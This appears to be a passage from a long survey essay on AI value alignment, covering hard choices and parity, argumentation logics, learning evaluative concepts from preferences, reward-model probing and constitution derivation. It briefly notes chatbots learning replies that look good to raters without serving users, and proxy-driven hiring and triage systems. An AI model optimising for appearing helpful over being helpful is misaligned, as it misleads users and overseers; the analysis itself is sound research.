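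For fixed rules like this one, the reply is convincing, and stating the rate openly is better than hiding it in a parameter. The reply is much weaker as a claim about what a person values. Wang points out that the same choice of Lisbon could come from someone who preferred it, someone who found the cities incommensurable and picked one, or someone who found the choice hard and formed a preference by deliberating.

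Repeated choices are more informative. If the woman chooses A over B on Monday and B over A+ on Tuesday, no single weight fits both choices, because the first requires $w$ to be at least 0.5 and the second requires it to be below 0.48. She might have changed her mind or made a mistake, so one such pair proves little. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl (2019) and by Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti (2023) as evidence that people have incomplete preferences. They still consider a single scale reasonable in narrow settings such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost.

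### Chang's Parity Framework

In a 2025 workshop draft, Chang blames much of the failure to align AI on two mistakes about values. The first is to assume that a system can achieve an evaluative goal in a wide range of circumstances by pursuing a non-evaluative proxy. Amazon wanted a recruitment system to find the best candidates, but trained it to find people who resembled earlier successful hires. Most of those hires were men, and the system marked down CVs that mentioned activities such as captaining a women's chess club. Another system, meant to find the sickest patients, predicted their medical costs instead. It missed more than half of the Black patients it should have found, because less had been spent on their care.

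The second mistake is to assume that if two options are comparable, one must be better than, worse than, or as good as the other. Chang calls this assumption Trichotomy. A system built on it can recommend either option or a coin toss, but it can't report that the choice is hard.

Chang proposes the Parity Framework to avoid both mistakes. A hiring system would take evaluative facts as its inputs, such as whether a candidate is a productive worker, instead of the name of the candidate's university. These facts could come from the judgments of people who know the candidate, or the system could infer them from other evidence in a separate step. Because different values matter in different kinds of decision, Chang wants many small systems instead of one large one. A factory and a philosophy department, for example, would use different hiring criteria.

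Her main example is a factory choosing between Arun, who is very productive, and Bing, who is less productive but a creative problem-solver and a better colleague. The system finds that they are on a par and refers the choice to the hiring committee. The committee can respond in two ways:

- It can commit to productivity, making it part of what the firm stands for. The system then increases the weight on productivity by the smallest amount that puts Arun ahead, and uses the new weight for later candidates.
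- It can "drift", which means choosing Arun for his good qualities without giving productivity any special standing. The system records the choice but continues to treat similar pairs as hard.

Chang insists that the commitment has to be real. If the committee only pretends to commit to productivity, the system will rank a later candidate, Charlie, above Delicia because he is slightly more productive, even though the choice is still hard by the committee's actual values. Chang also thinks that a system couldn't replace the committee even if it predicted the committee's commitments perfectly, because committing itself gives an option its extra value. People who doubt this can still want a system to refer hard choices to them.

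### Could anyone build it?

The first part of the framework is the least clear in practice. The software has to receive the fact that Arun is productive in some form, probably as a score from people's judgments or from another model. ValuePilot already chooses using such scores. Chang replies that her system would process the content of the judgment rather than the fact that somebody made it, but it's hard to say what a programmer would do differently. She also concedes in a note that an AI might in principle track the enormous pattern of non-evaluative facts that goes with each value. Using judgments as inputs may well improve on copying past hires, but the system would also take in the errors in those judgments.

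The second part is easier to build, at least in a simple form. Wang suggests giving a system several reward models with slightly different weights and letting it form a preference only when they all agree. This replaces the continuous range of weights in the migration example with a handful of weights. Wang doesn't test the idea, and somebody would have to choose the weights and explain, for example, why 0.30 is reasonable and 0.29 is not, which is difficult.

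A wider range of weights also leaves more pairs for people to rank. Suppose that options have independent scores on two values, spread evenly between 0 and 1. With weights from 0.3 to 0.7, about 24% of pairs are unranked, compared with about 7% with weights from 0.45 to 0.55. A hiring committee would probably see a higher share of unranked pairs, because candidates who are worse in every respect rarely reach a shortlist.

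Chang wants an update after a commitment to leave the system's other rankings as they were, but this is difficult. Suppose the system has already classed B and a fourth country, which scores 0.8 on freedom and 0.3 on security, as a hard choice for the woman. She then commits to freedom and chooses A over B. To rank A above B, the system has to drop every weight up to 0.5. But the fourth country also beats B at every weight above 0.5, so that choice stops being hard as well. She may welcome this if she really committed to freedom, but if she committed to her home country, the system has inferred the wrong preference from her choice.

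This difficulty arises in a model with a single range of weights, and Chang's team is working on different mathematics. Fine's *A Numerical Model for Parity and Imprecision* proposes representing the approximate differences in value between options instead of assigning each option a value, even an approximate one. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes the team's project as a one-year effort with simplified "toy" models. The team is working on a recruitment system and an app that uses a language model to help people with personal hard choices. Neither would show whether the approach works for a general-purpose chatbot.

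Some systems have no time to ask anyone. Wang points out that a self-driving car that returned every hard choice to its driver would be useless and probably dangerous. Picking at random seems wrong when lives are at stake. The car could also change its own objectives until it had a preference, as people sometimes do, but Wang thinks that no current technology can do this the way people can, and that allowing it would make a system's goals harder to control. Goodman (2021) concludes that there are choices AI can't and shouldn't resolve. Chang accepts that her design would be slow, and argues that an area full of hard choices is a poor place for automation anyway. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she also admits that the fix will be expensive.

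### Trade-offs with their reasons attached

A weight of 0.6 on freedom doesn't show why it is 0.6. Some older work in logic and law represents the reasons directly, and the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon uses a case that shows how. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. He will die unless he enters Carla's house while she is out and takes some of hers. Suppose this leaves enough for Carla.

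The philosopher John Horty, in *Reasons as Defaults* (2012), treats reasons as default rules of the form "if X, then normally Y". When X is true, it is a reason for Y. Two defaults apply to Hal:

- If taking something would save a life, take it.
- If something belongs to another person, leave it alone.

When two defaults apply and support conflicting conclusions, the one with higher priority overrides the other. If saving a life has priority, Hal should take the insulin. If neither default has priority, the theory allows either conclusion, much as the range of weights leaves A and B unranked.

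The priorities can follow from further defaults. For instance, saving a life might have priority here because Carla can replace her insulin but Hal can't replace his life. A system that reasoned this way could report which consideration was outweighed and why. Horty's theory also lets one fact cancel a reason without outweighing it. If Carla once told Hal to help himself, her ownership no longer counts against taking the insulin.

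Bench-Capon's value-based argumentation (2003) starts from arguments that attack one another. Each argument promotes a value, and an audience is a ranking of the values. An attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the value of the attacked argument higher. An audience accepts an argument if nothing successfully attacks it, or if other accepted arguments defeat its attackers. A simplified version of Hal's case has three arguments:

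1. Hal may take the insulin, because he would die without it (life).
2. He may not, because it belongs to Carla (property).
3. He will replace it, so Carla will lose nothing (property).

The first two attack each other, and the third attacks the second.

| Audience | Accepts if Hal can't replace the insulin | Accepts if he can |
|---|---|---|
| Life before property | 1 | 1 and 3 |
| Property before life | 2 | 1 and 3 |

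When Hal can replace the insulin, the third argument removes the objection of people who put property first, so they change their verdict without changing their values. Every audience then agrees, just as A beats C at every weight.

Both systems handle amounts badly. If life ranks above property, saving a life justifies burning down a street as much as it justifies taking a vial of insulin. In the basic versions, several weaker reasons can't together outweigh a stronger one. Someone must also write down the defaults or arguments, although Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models could translate ordinary language into a formal system that does the reasoning. They think the logic is well developed and mostly needs to be connected with probability, decision theory and machine learning.

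In the migration case, where amounts matter, arguments could help by narrowing the range of weights. Suppose the woman argues that her children would grow up in B afraid to speak their minds, and decides that this rules out any weight on freedom below 0.55. A then beats B at every remaining weight, and a system that stored her argument could show why. If her children later decided to study abroad, the system could restore the weights she had excluded, and the choice would be hard again.

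## Learning evaluative concepts from choices and labels

The woman choosing a country could tell a system how much weight she gives to freedom. Annotators who compare chatbot replies usually just mark the one they prefer. A system then has to infer which concepts they applied and how much each one counted, which is sometimes impossible no matter how many choices it has.

Suppose replies vary only in considerateness $c$, from 0 to 1, and length $l$, in words. In a typical training pair, one reply scores (0.9, 250) and the other (0.2, 70), and people nearly always prefer the first. Two very different reward models fit this:

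$$r_1 = 5c \qquad\qquad r_2 = 0.02\,l$$

The first reply scores 3.5 higher than the second under $r_1$ and 3.6 higher under $r_2$, so the Bradley–Terry model gives people's choice a probability of about 0.97 in both cases. But between a kind reply of 40 words, (0.9, 40), and a curt one of 200 words, (0.2, 200), the probability of preferring the kind reply is 0.97 under $r_1$ and 0.04 under $r_2$.

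### Why more of the same choices can't help

If considerateness has weight $w_c$ and length has weight $w_l$, the training pairs determine only that $0.7w_c + 180w_l$ is about 3.5. The weights $(w_c, w_l)$ could be (5, 0), (0, 0.0194) or (10, −0.0194), the last of which describes someone who loves considerateness and dislikes long replies. A million more pairs with the same differences would let us estimate the 3.5 more precisely, but not tell us which of these weights is right.

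In real data, some considerate replies are short, so more choices do help a learner distinguish considerateness from length, but slowly. As a rule of thumb from regression, if the differences in considerateness and length between the two replies in each comparison have a correlation of $\rho$, the learner needs about $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as many comparisons as it would if they were uncorrelated. That is about 5 times as many at a correlation of 0.9 and 50 times as many at 0.99.

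One choice between the kind, short reply and the curt, long one is much more informative. Picking the kind reply is about 25 times as likely under $r_1$ as under $r_2$, so seeing that choice should move someone from even odds to 96% confidence in $r_1$. Developers can write such pairs themselves, for example by padding a curt reply without making it kinder.

They could also ask annotators which reply is more considerate. A learner that sees only text needs such labels because it isn't given $c$ as a number. But in the original pairs the more considerate reply is also the longer one, so the learner could learn that "considerate" means "long". The labels therefore have to include pairs in which the more considerate reply is not the longer one. Even with a perfect measure of considerateness, the learner would still have to infer how much anyone cares about it from choices or from the reasons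 people write down.

### When the concept itself is unknown

In 2020, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth described a deeper version of this difficulty, which he called the pointers problem. He argued that people's values concern variables in their own model of the world, and that these variables may not match anything in a system's model. An annotator who wants considerate replies, for example, cares about how the reader will feel. The reader's feelings aren't in the text, so the system needs something in its own model that corresponds to them. Sometimes nothing in the system's model could correspond to what a person values, as when someone wants to keep a dead grandfather's spirit content.

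Andreea Bobu and her colleagues worked on a more tractable case, in which a robot's reward function lacks a feature that a person cares about. Suppose a robot arm is carrying coffee and someone pushes it away from a laptop. A robot with no feature for distance from the laptop may attribute the push to a feature it does have, such as height above the table. In the group's 2021 method, the person teaches the missing feature by guiding the arm from right above the laptop, where the feature is strong, to a position where it is weak. Earlier positions should score higher on the feature than later ones, so one movement provides many ordered pairs. The robot fits a neural network to these pairs and then learns how much the feature matters.

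Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, studied what happens when an observer ignores a person's concepts. In their example, Alice would much rather have coffee at a family bakery than at a fast food place. The bakery is in a courtyard that she could reach through an unlocked building, but she thinks of all the buildings as obstacles, so she goes to the fast food place. An observer who assumes she knows the way to the bakery concludes that she prefers the fast food place.

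The remedy is to infer the reward $R$ together with $\tilde{T}$, the person's simplified picture of how the world works, from their behaviour $\zeta$:

$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde{T})\,P(R, \tilde{T})$$

An invented calculation shows the difference. Alice makes three trips. On the first, the bakery is on an open street and she goes there. On the other two, it is in the courtyard and she gets fast food. Suppose that 95% of the time, she goes to the best place she thinks she can reach.

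| Hypothesis | Probability of the three trips |
|---|---|
| Prefers the bakery, knows about the unlocked building | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.002 |
| Prefers the bakery, doesn't know | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857 |
| Prefers fast food, whether or not she knows | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045 |

An observer who assumes that she knows is 95% sure that she prefers fast food. An observer who starts out thinking she is equally likely to know or not know is about 90% sure that she prefers the bakery. The first trip makes this inference possible because it is the only one on which her preference and her ignorance lead to different places.

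Rane and colleagues found the same pattern with simulated walkers in three small mazes. When a walker preferred one goal but didn't realise that some squares were passable, the joint model identified the preferred goal, even though the walker had reached it in only one of the three mazes. The reward-only model chose the wrong goal with high confidence. A hundred people who watched the same routes gave answers closer to the joint model's. However, the researchers asked them directly whether the walker knew about the passable squares, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have thought of this unprompted.

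Alice lacks a fact about a building, which is very different from a concept like cruelty. The joint model also selected between only two pictures of the maze, both supplied by the researchers.

*Concept Alignment* (2024) argues that AI systems need to understand the world through human concepts before anyone tries to align their values. It gives the example of an adult and a child trying to agree on a fair division of juice. Both could want equal shares and still disagree if, say, the child judges the amount by the height of the glass. The concepts may not need to come first, though, since the joint model learns Alice's picture of the city and her preference at the same time.

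### Paying for labels or guessing them

Later work applied these ideas to text, where concepts already have names and a language model can at least attempt to apply them. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, built a reward model in which a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ affects the reward only through ten named concepts:

$$r(x, y) = w_1(x)\,c_1(x, y) + \dots + w_{10}(x)\,c_{10}(x, y)$$

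The concepts are helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. Each concept's weight depends on the prompt, so truthfulness can count for more in medical advice than in a limerick. The model learns to score replies on each concept from labels that show which of two replies does better on it, and learns the weights from overall preferences.

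With 10,000 pairs there would be 100,000 concept labels to collect, so the team bought only the most useful ones. In each round, it selected a batch of questions, obtained the answers and retrained the model. The best selection rule maximised expected information gain:

$$\text{gain} = H(\bar{p}) - \overline{H(p)}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the first reply wins on a concept under one plausible version of the model, the bars are averages over versions, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If one version gives 0.95 and another 0.05, the gain is 0.71 bits. If both give 0.5, the gain is zero because their predictions are the same. In the opening example, a version that treated length as considerateness would rate the kind, short reply differently from the others, so this rule would tend to select the label that reveals the error.

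On the UltraFeedback dataset, this rule improved the concept scores faster than random selection did, but predictions of overall preferences were about equally accurate under every rule. The benefit of better concepts may not show up on a test set that resembles the training set, because such a set may contain few pairs on which they would change the prediction. The rewards $5c$ and $0.02l$ would also tie on such a test.

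The larger limitation is that GPT-4o supplied the concept labels, so the experiment measures how efficiently a model can learn helpfulness as GPT-4o labels it. The concept scores can also stop matching their names, because the model trains on preferences and concept labels together. If long replies tend to be preferred, the "helpfulness" score might partly measure length where no label prevents it.

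Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, had a different use for concepts. Developers often train a chatbot in rounds, in which it writes replies, a reward model or the chatbot's own implicit reward picks the better ones, and the chatbot trains on the result. A slight bias towards one feature can then grow with every round. Their method tries to keep the original mix of features:

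1. GPT-4o reads each pair in the original data, along with the recorded choice, and guesses which features decided it. It picks one of five features in each of five categories (style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness).
2. Five classifiers learn to predict these features from the user's prompt alone.
3. For new prompts, the method adjusts the predictions so that their overall mix matches the original data. If clarity decided 30% of the original choices on style, it gets 30% of the new prompts too.
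4. GPT-4o turns the features into written instructions, and the chatbot writes two replies under two versions of them.
5. The chatbot's own implicit reward picks a winner, and the chatbot trains on the pair.

After four rounds, a chatbot based on Mistral 7B had a length-adjusted win rate of 15.2% against GPT-4, compared with 14.2% and 13.1% for two similar methods without features. Its replies were also shorter, averaging 1,187 characters compared with 2,412 and 1,709, although the method does not target length directly. This fits the idea that replies grow longer when training no longer reflects why people preferred the longer ones.

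The win rates are weaker evidence for the features themselves. With randomly assigned features, the rate was 11.6%, so matching features to prompts does matter. But without a separate technique that makes the two sets of instructions more similar in each round, the rate was only 12.3%, lower than either rival's. The first step is also a guess. GPT-4o has to pick a feature in every category, so it can't record that tone made no difference. Given only the choice between the flurk replies, it might well have attributed that choice to the detail.

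### Rules and weights that differ between people

The two-stage model in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* learns how each person processes a feature before weighing it. For each feature $i$ of an option $x$, the model fits a curve $h_i$ instead of a single weight:

$$P(x \succ y) = \sigma\Bigl(\sum_i \bigl[h_i(x_i) - h_i(y_i)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

The curves may bend or jump but not change direction, and the shape of one curve may depend on another feature. In the kidney study, the curves for participant P4 rose steeply from zero dependents to one, then much less. P4 seemed to care about the years of life a transplant would add only when a patient had no dependents, and ignored past crimes almost entirely. Logistic regression also showed that dependents mattered and crimes didn't, but it couldn't capture the jump because it fits a straight line to each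 feature.

The curves and the straight lines describe P4 quite differently but predicted P4's choices about equally well, at 78% and 76%. The clearest evidence for the curves comes from simulated decision-makers whose rules the researchers wrote, such as giving a point to anyone who had waited more than six years. The model recovered such rules and averaged 89% accuracy, compared with 85% for logistic regression.

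One could ask P4 to choose between two patients who differ only in having one dependent or three. The straight lines predict a clear preference for the patient with three, and the curves predict a much weaker one. If the curves are right, P4 has reduced the number of dependents to something like whether the patient has any, which is at least a step from a feature towards a concept.

People may also agree about what a value means but care about it to different degrees. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, therefore learn what values mean separately from how much people care about them. They call the meaning of a set of values a grounding, which gives each option a score $A_v$ for how well the option fits each value $v$. A group's value system is a set of positive weights on the values that add up to 1, and the group's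 overall score for an option is the weighted sum of the $A_v$.

The method needs each person to compare options in two ways, by which fits a particular value better and by which they prefer. The value comparisons train a grounding that everybody shares. The preference comparisons train the weights, while an algorithm sorts people into groups with similar preferences.

Suppose a kind, long reply scores 0.9 on considerateness and 0.2 on brevity, and a curt, short one scores 0.2 and 0.9. Half the users give considerateness a weight of 0.8 and brevity 0.2, and the other half do the reverse. The first half would score the kind reply 0.76 and the curt one 0.34, and the second half would reverse those scores, even though all the users agree about which reply is kind. If a model used the average weight of 0.5 for each concept, both replies would score 0.55, and it would miss that every user prefers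 one to the other.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues define three measures of how well such a model describes a society:

- **Coherence** is the share of people's judgments about individual values that the shared grounding reproduces.
- **Representativeness** is the share of people's preferences that their group's weights reproduce. In the example, one set of weights can reach at most 50%, and two sets reach 100%.
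- **Conciseness** is how often the two most similar groups disagree. It is zero if two groups would make all the same choices, in which case the model could merge them.

They apply the method to real choices between train journeys and check whether the groups it finds match purposes such as shopping or business. Travel is a sensible place to start, since people probably agree more about what makes a journey quick than about what makes an answer honest.

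The assumption of a shared grounding is the one most likely to fail for thick concepts. If two thirds of people call a misleading but true answer dishonest and one third call it honest, no shared grounding can have a coherence above 67% on such cases, though the measure does at least show the failure. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the approach to reinforcement learning. It starts from each person's own grounding but still requires a consensus grounding to compare people's value systems.

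### Whether a large model finds the features unaided

Many developers would say that concept labels are unnecessary. A large language model has read enough to tell kind replies from long ones, and a big preference dataset contains plenty of pairs in which the kinder reply isn't the longer one. Training should then find the right features without anyone naming them. It might also find features that a fixed list leaves out, such as snarkiness, which isn't among Laguna and colleagues' ten concepts. Consistent with this view, they report that concept labels no longer improved performance when they used language models that had probably seen UltraFeedback. They suspect that the data had leaked into these models, but a sceptic could say that the models already had the concepts.

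Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer a more direct test, MRMBench, in *Probing Preference Representations*. They freeze a reward model and take the list of numbers it computes just before the final reward. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict people's ratings of a reply from those numbers. If the probe succeeds, the reward model must contain information about those ratings in a form that is easy to read.

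There are six probes. In the easier version of the test, each makes a yes-or-no judgment, such as helpful or unhelpful. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the reward models:

| Probe | RM-Gemma-2B | GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.5 | 90.9 | 87.5 |
| Helpfulness | 71.7 | 71.1 | 74.7 |
| Correctness | 74.5 | 72.6 | 75.6 |
| Coherence | 72.5 | 69.9 | 72.6 |
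| Complexity | 90.9 | 91.1 | 90.9 |
| Verbosity | 82.2 | 82.2 | 82.2 |
| Average | 74.4 | 79.6 | 80.6 |

Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models capture human preferences, though none ranks high on every dimension. The scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Many of the models get exactly 90.9 on complexity and 82.2 on verbosity. UltraRM-13B, an unrelated model with 13 billion parameters, has nearly the same six scores as RM-Gemma-2B, but in different rows, as if someone had shifted them by mistake. The most likely explanation is that the probes for both models gave the most common answer nearly every time, and that a probe that has learned nothing scores roughly 74.4%.

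If so, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B's entire advantage comes from harmlessness. On helpfulness, it scores slightly worse than a probe that labels every reply helpful. It could still contain some information about helpfulness, because only 58% of the training replies were helpful and the test set seems to have had a higher share. A score that weighted both classes equally would show whether it does.

There is good evidence that some reward models learn to recognise harm without a separate label for it, but little evidence here that they learn the other five concepts. All the models are small by current standards, and larger ones may do better.

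Other results suggest that the probes measure something useful. Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models on different amounts of data and used each to train a chatbot. Probe scores correlated with chatbot quality above 0.8 on every dimension, though more training data could have improved both. In another experiment, they skipped training examples that lay far from all the clusters the model had formed for the six dimensions. The chatbot's win rate rose from 57.3% to 62.5%, whereas skipping the same number of examples at random lowered it to 54.3%.

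Even a perfect probe shows only that a model contains information, not that the reward depends on it. A model could represent both $c$ and $l$ and compute its reward as $0.02l$. A probe for considerateness would then succeed, but the model would still give the curt, long reply a higher reward. To find out what the reward depends on, researchers have to change one thing at a time, either in the replies or inside the model, as Cho and colleagues did when they reversed the direction for moral goodness.

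### Richer features and people who disagree

Better features also don't help with disagreement between annotators. Suppose three annotators each care most about a different concept, and they rank three replies 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. Two of the three prefer reply 1 to reply 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1. Each annotator is consistent, but no set of rewards can put 1 above 2, 2 above 3 and 3 above 1. The best a single reward model can do is score all three replies equally and predict 50% for each pair, where the true figure is 67%.

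Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use a cycle with these proportions to argue that richer features don't always help. They split a reward model's avoidable error into embedding loss, which comes from features too coarse to tell replies apart, and agreement cost, which comes from pooled preferences that no single reward can fit. Richer features reduce embedding loss but can increase agreement cost, because they reveal conflicts that coarse features hide. With jokes, types of sushi and simulated data, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose as the number of dimensions grew, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number.

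The first two findings are convincing, but the third should be interpreted carefully. If the features can't distinguish reply 1 from reply 3, the best reward model still predicts 50% for every pair, so the error moves from agreement cost to embedding loss but its total stays the same. More generally, a reward model can ignore extra detail in its features, so adding detail never makes the best possible model fit the same data worse. Where the total error rose, the cause was presumably how the team fitted the rewards or estimated the error.

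This still counts against relying on a large model alone. Such a model might represent every relevant feature perfectly and yet fail because it gives everyone the same reward. But a model with ten named concepts and one set of weights would fail on the same cycle. Giving each group its own weights, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' method does, would remove the cycle.

### What a helpfulness score measures

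Nearly all these methods treat a dataset's labels as the concept. In MRMBench, the helpfulness labels are ratings from 0 to 4, with 4 given to a reply "completely aligned with the spirit of what the prompt was asking for". The easier version of the test counts ratings of 3 and 4 as helpful and the rest as unhelpful. A model that predicts these labels perfectly has learned how annotators rate replies when they read them.

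Annotators themselves wouldn't treat these ratings as final. Suppose one of them gives a recipe a 4, then cooks it and finds that it has ten times too much salt. She would say that the reply had never been helpful. Her rating was an estimate of how well the reply would serve the user, and it was wrong. A model trained on her first ratings learns to repeat such mistakes, and a chatbot trained against that model learns to write recipes that look good to someone who hasn't cooked them.

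The ratings are still useful, because developers can't learn the concept without relying on people's judgments. But developers can collect better-informed judgments. Annotators could rate a reply, follow its advice or run its code, and then rate it again. If 12 of 100 replies seem helpful at first but turn out to be unhelpful, and the other ratings don't change, a model that predicts the first ratings perfectly will match only 88% of the second ratings.

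Developers can also keep the reply the same and change what the user needs. A full solution to a homework problem should score lower for helpfulness when the student has asked for a hint. If the predicted score barely changes, the model has probably learned what helpful replies tend to look like rather than how to judge whether a reply meets the user's need. The person who received a reply is often the better-informed judge of whether it was considerate, because anyone else has to guess how it felt to read.

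## Learning from the reasons people give

Annotators can write down why they preferred a reply as well as marking their choice. How much this adds depends on how often people give a reason that wasn't the real one. Suppose an annotator prefers a reply that is both more considerate and longer, and the two qualities are equally likely to have decided the choice. The annotator writes that the reply was more considerate. If people write this 80% of the time when considerateness decided the choice and 30% of the time when length did (both numbers are invented), the probability that considerateness decided it rises from 50% to 73%. If people write it 80% of the time in either case, perhaps because "it was longer" sounds like a weak reason, the probability stays at 50%.

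A written reason can also name a concept that is missing from a developer's list, as the flurk annotator did with "snarky".

### From written reasons to a constitution

In this field, a constitution is a list of principles in ordinary language that developers use to train or guide an AI model. Inverse Constitutional AI, which Findeis and colleagues introduced in 2025, starts from recorded preferences and derives a constitution that could explain them. A language model takes each pair of replies, along with the annotator's choice between them, and generates candidate principles that could explain the choice. The method groups similar candidates and keeps the ones that best predict choices across the dataset.

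Bell and colleagues developed Grounded Constitutional AI, which replaces the guesses with principles based on the reasons annotators wrote. It also uses general statements about how AI should behave, because annotators rarely comment on problems the chatbots in front of them don't have. In HelpSteer2, only 2.5% of the written reasons contained a word related to safety, and 0.7% a word related to fairness. The figures were 10.7% and 11.5% in PRISM, a dataset in which people described what they wanted from AI before they talked to any chatbots.

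The method has four steps:

1. **Candidate principles.** A language model rewrites each reason as a general principle. One annotator preferred a reply because it set out a structured plan for explaining a topic, and the model turned this into advice to provide a clear and detailed outline. The model also splits each general statement into separate principles, such as being friendly and remembering past conversations.
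2. **Clustering.** Another model represents each principle as a list of numbers, so that principles with similar meanings are close together, and an algorithm groups them. For principles from reasons, a similarity threshold determines how many groups there are. The inverse method fixes the number in advance, which can force unrelated principles together. For the general statements, the group uses an algorithm meant to keep smaller bodies of opinion represented.
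3. **Summary.** A language model condenses the five principles nearest the centre of each group into one. The inverse method picks one principle from each group at random.
4. **Scoring.** For each principle that came from reasons, a language model goes through the recorded pairs and picks the reply that fits the principle better, or marks the principle as irrelevant. The principle's score is

$$\frac{\text{correct predictions}}{\text{relevant pairs} + 9}$$

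Adding 9 to the denominator lowers the scores of principles that rarely apply. A principle that gets 8 out of 10 relevant pairs right scores 0.42, while one that gets 600 out of 1,000 right scores 0.59. General statements come with no choices to predict, so the method ranks the principles drawn from them by how similar the members of each group are, as a rough sign of consensus. The final constitution takes the top five principles from each source.

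The candidate principles come from annotators' reasons, but the scoring step selects among them using the annotators' choices. This brings back some of the ambiguity that the reasons were supposed to remove, because "be considerate" and "be detailed" get similar scores if considerate replies are usually detailed. A developer could instead count how many annotators gave each reason. Bell and colleagues accept that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well, but think written reasons bring the result closer to the principles annotators actually used.

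### Comparing the two constitutions

The group used each method to produce a constitution of ten principles. The inverse constitution is mostly about presentation, with principles such as keeping a clear, focused structure and using engaging language. The grounded one also asks the AI to be accurate, impartial and kind, and to avoid giving false or harmful information. Of the 51 people who compared the two lists, most preferred the grounded one:

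| Question | Grounded | Inverse | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which do you personally prefer? | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| Which is better for governing AI across the US? | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Which has more moral grounding? | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| Which could a diverse community more reasonably accept? | 25 | 10 | 16 |
| Which is more coherent? | 25 | 9 | 16 |

Another 50 people rated six principles each, one at a time, and the advantage disappeared. On a five-point scale, their average personal agreement was 4.57 for the inverse principles and 4.44 for the grounded ones. The inverse principles scored slightly higher on all nine measures, but the gap exceeded its margin of error only for fairness (0.25) and, narrowly, for resistance to distortion (0.18). The paper's text reports only one such difference. Two of its tables also assign six of the twenty principles to different constitutions, but the average scores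 differ by at most about a tenth of a point under either labelling.

Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. A simpler explanation is that people who see one principle at a time can't notice what is missing. Keeping a clear structure is a good principle, but ten principles about structure and detail don't cover lying. One participant preferred the grounded constitution because it was the only one that dealt with false or harmful information.

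The group then trained two copies of Mistral 7B, a small open model, one on each constitution. They did about equally well on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (62.4% for the grounded model and 62.1% for the inverse one), and on BBQ, a test of social bias (42.3% and 42.7%). Their answers differed much more on 100 red-teaming prompts, which are prompts designed to provoke harmful answers:

| Theme in the answer | Grounded | Inverse |
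|---|---|---|
| Reduces harm or redirects the user | 75% | 37% |
| Offers harmless resources or advice | 66% | 39% |
| Raises ethical considerations | 42% | 16% |
| Makes harmful or violent suggestions | 11% | 37% |
| Contains misinformation | 0% | 7% |

The researchers tagged these answers themselves, and most answers had only one tagger. Still, the gap in harmful suggestions is large, and it makes sense given that the inverse constitution doesn't mention harm.

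These results don't show that the annotators' reasons helped, because half of the grounded constitution came from PRISM, which the inverse method never used. The principles about harm, accuracy and impartiality fit the themes that were more common in PRISM. People's explanations suggest that these principles account for the grounded constitution's advantage, since all 70 explanations that mentioned valuing safety, ethics or fairness favoured it. The inverse method might have done as well with the same five general principles added. A fair test would give both constitutions those five and cluster and summarise the other candidates in the same way, so that the only difference was whether those candidates came from written reasons or from guesses.

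### Ranking a person's values

An older project comes closer to separating choices from reasons, and does so for each person. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert et al., 2024) used a 2020 survey about energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. The 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six options, such as having the municipality take the lead or leaving things to the market. They could also explain their choices, and 876 of them wrote 3,229 motivations in total. Annotators had labelled the values in these texts, and the paper used the five most common: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

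To rank a person's values from choices alone, the group first counted a value as relevant to an option if at least 20 motivations for that option mentioned it. A value's score is the total number of points the person gave to the options it is relevant to. Someone who gives the six options 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points gets 100 for cost-effectiveness, 80 for cooperation, 70 for nature, 60 for leadership and 30 for self-determination. To rank values from motivations alone, the group counted how often the person mentioned each value.

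A combined method infers people's values from their choices, then uses their stated motivations to correct those inferences. If someone gives points to energy storage and mentions only cooperation as the reason, the method stops counting those points towards cost-effectiveness. This approach is based on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that people who value something treat it as a reason when they deliberate. If that is right, the values behind a considered choice should appear in the person's explanation of it.

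The rankings of people's values differed greatly depending on whether they were based on choices or motivations. On average, leadership came first in the rankings based on motivations and last in those based on choices, where it was roughly level with self-determination. To test the rankings, two evaluators read people's choices and motivations and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. Where the evaluators agreed, the method that combined choices and motivations matched their judgment 2.64 times as often as the choice-based method did. The method based on motivations alone did nearly as well as the combined one.

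The 2.64 figure overstates the benefit of using motivations. Cost-effectiveness was relevant to all six options, so the choice-based method had to rank it first or tied for first for every participant. The evaluators had also read the motivations, which favoured any method that used them. They agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons they both made (45%, kappa = 0.247), and nobody asked the participants for their own judgments.

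Some motivations may also add little information beyond the choice itself. Of the 458 mentions of leadership, 349 supported the option "The municipality takes the lead", and 305 of the 391 mentions of self-determination supported "Inhabitants do it themselves". People may have chosen these options for those values, or they may have just repeated the option's name when asked to explain their choice.

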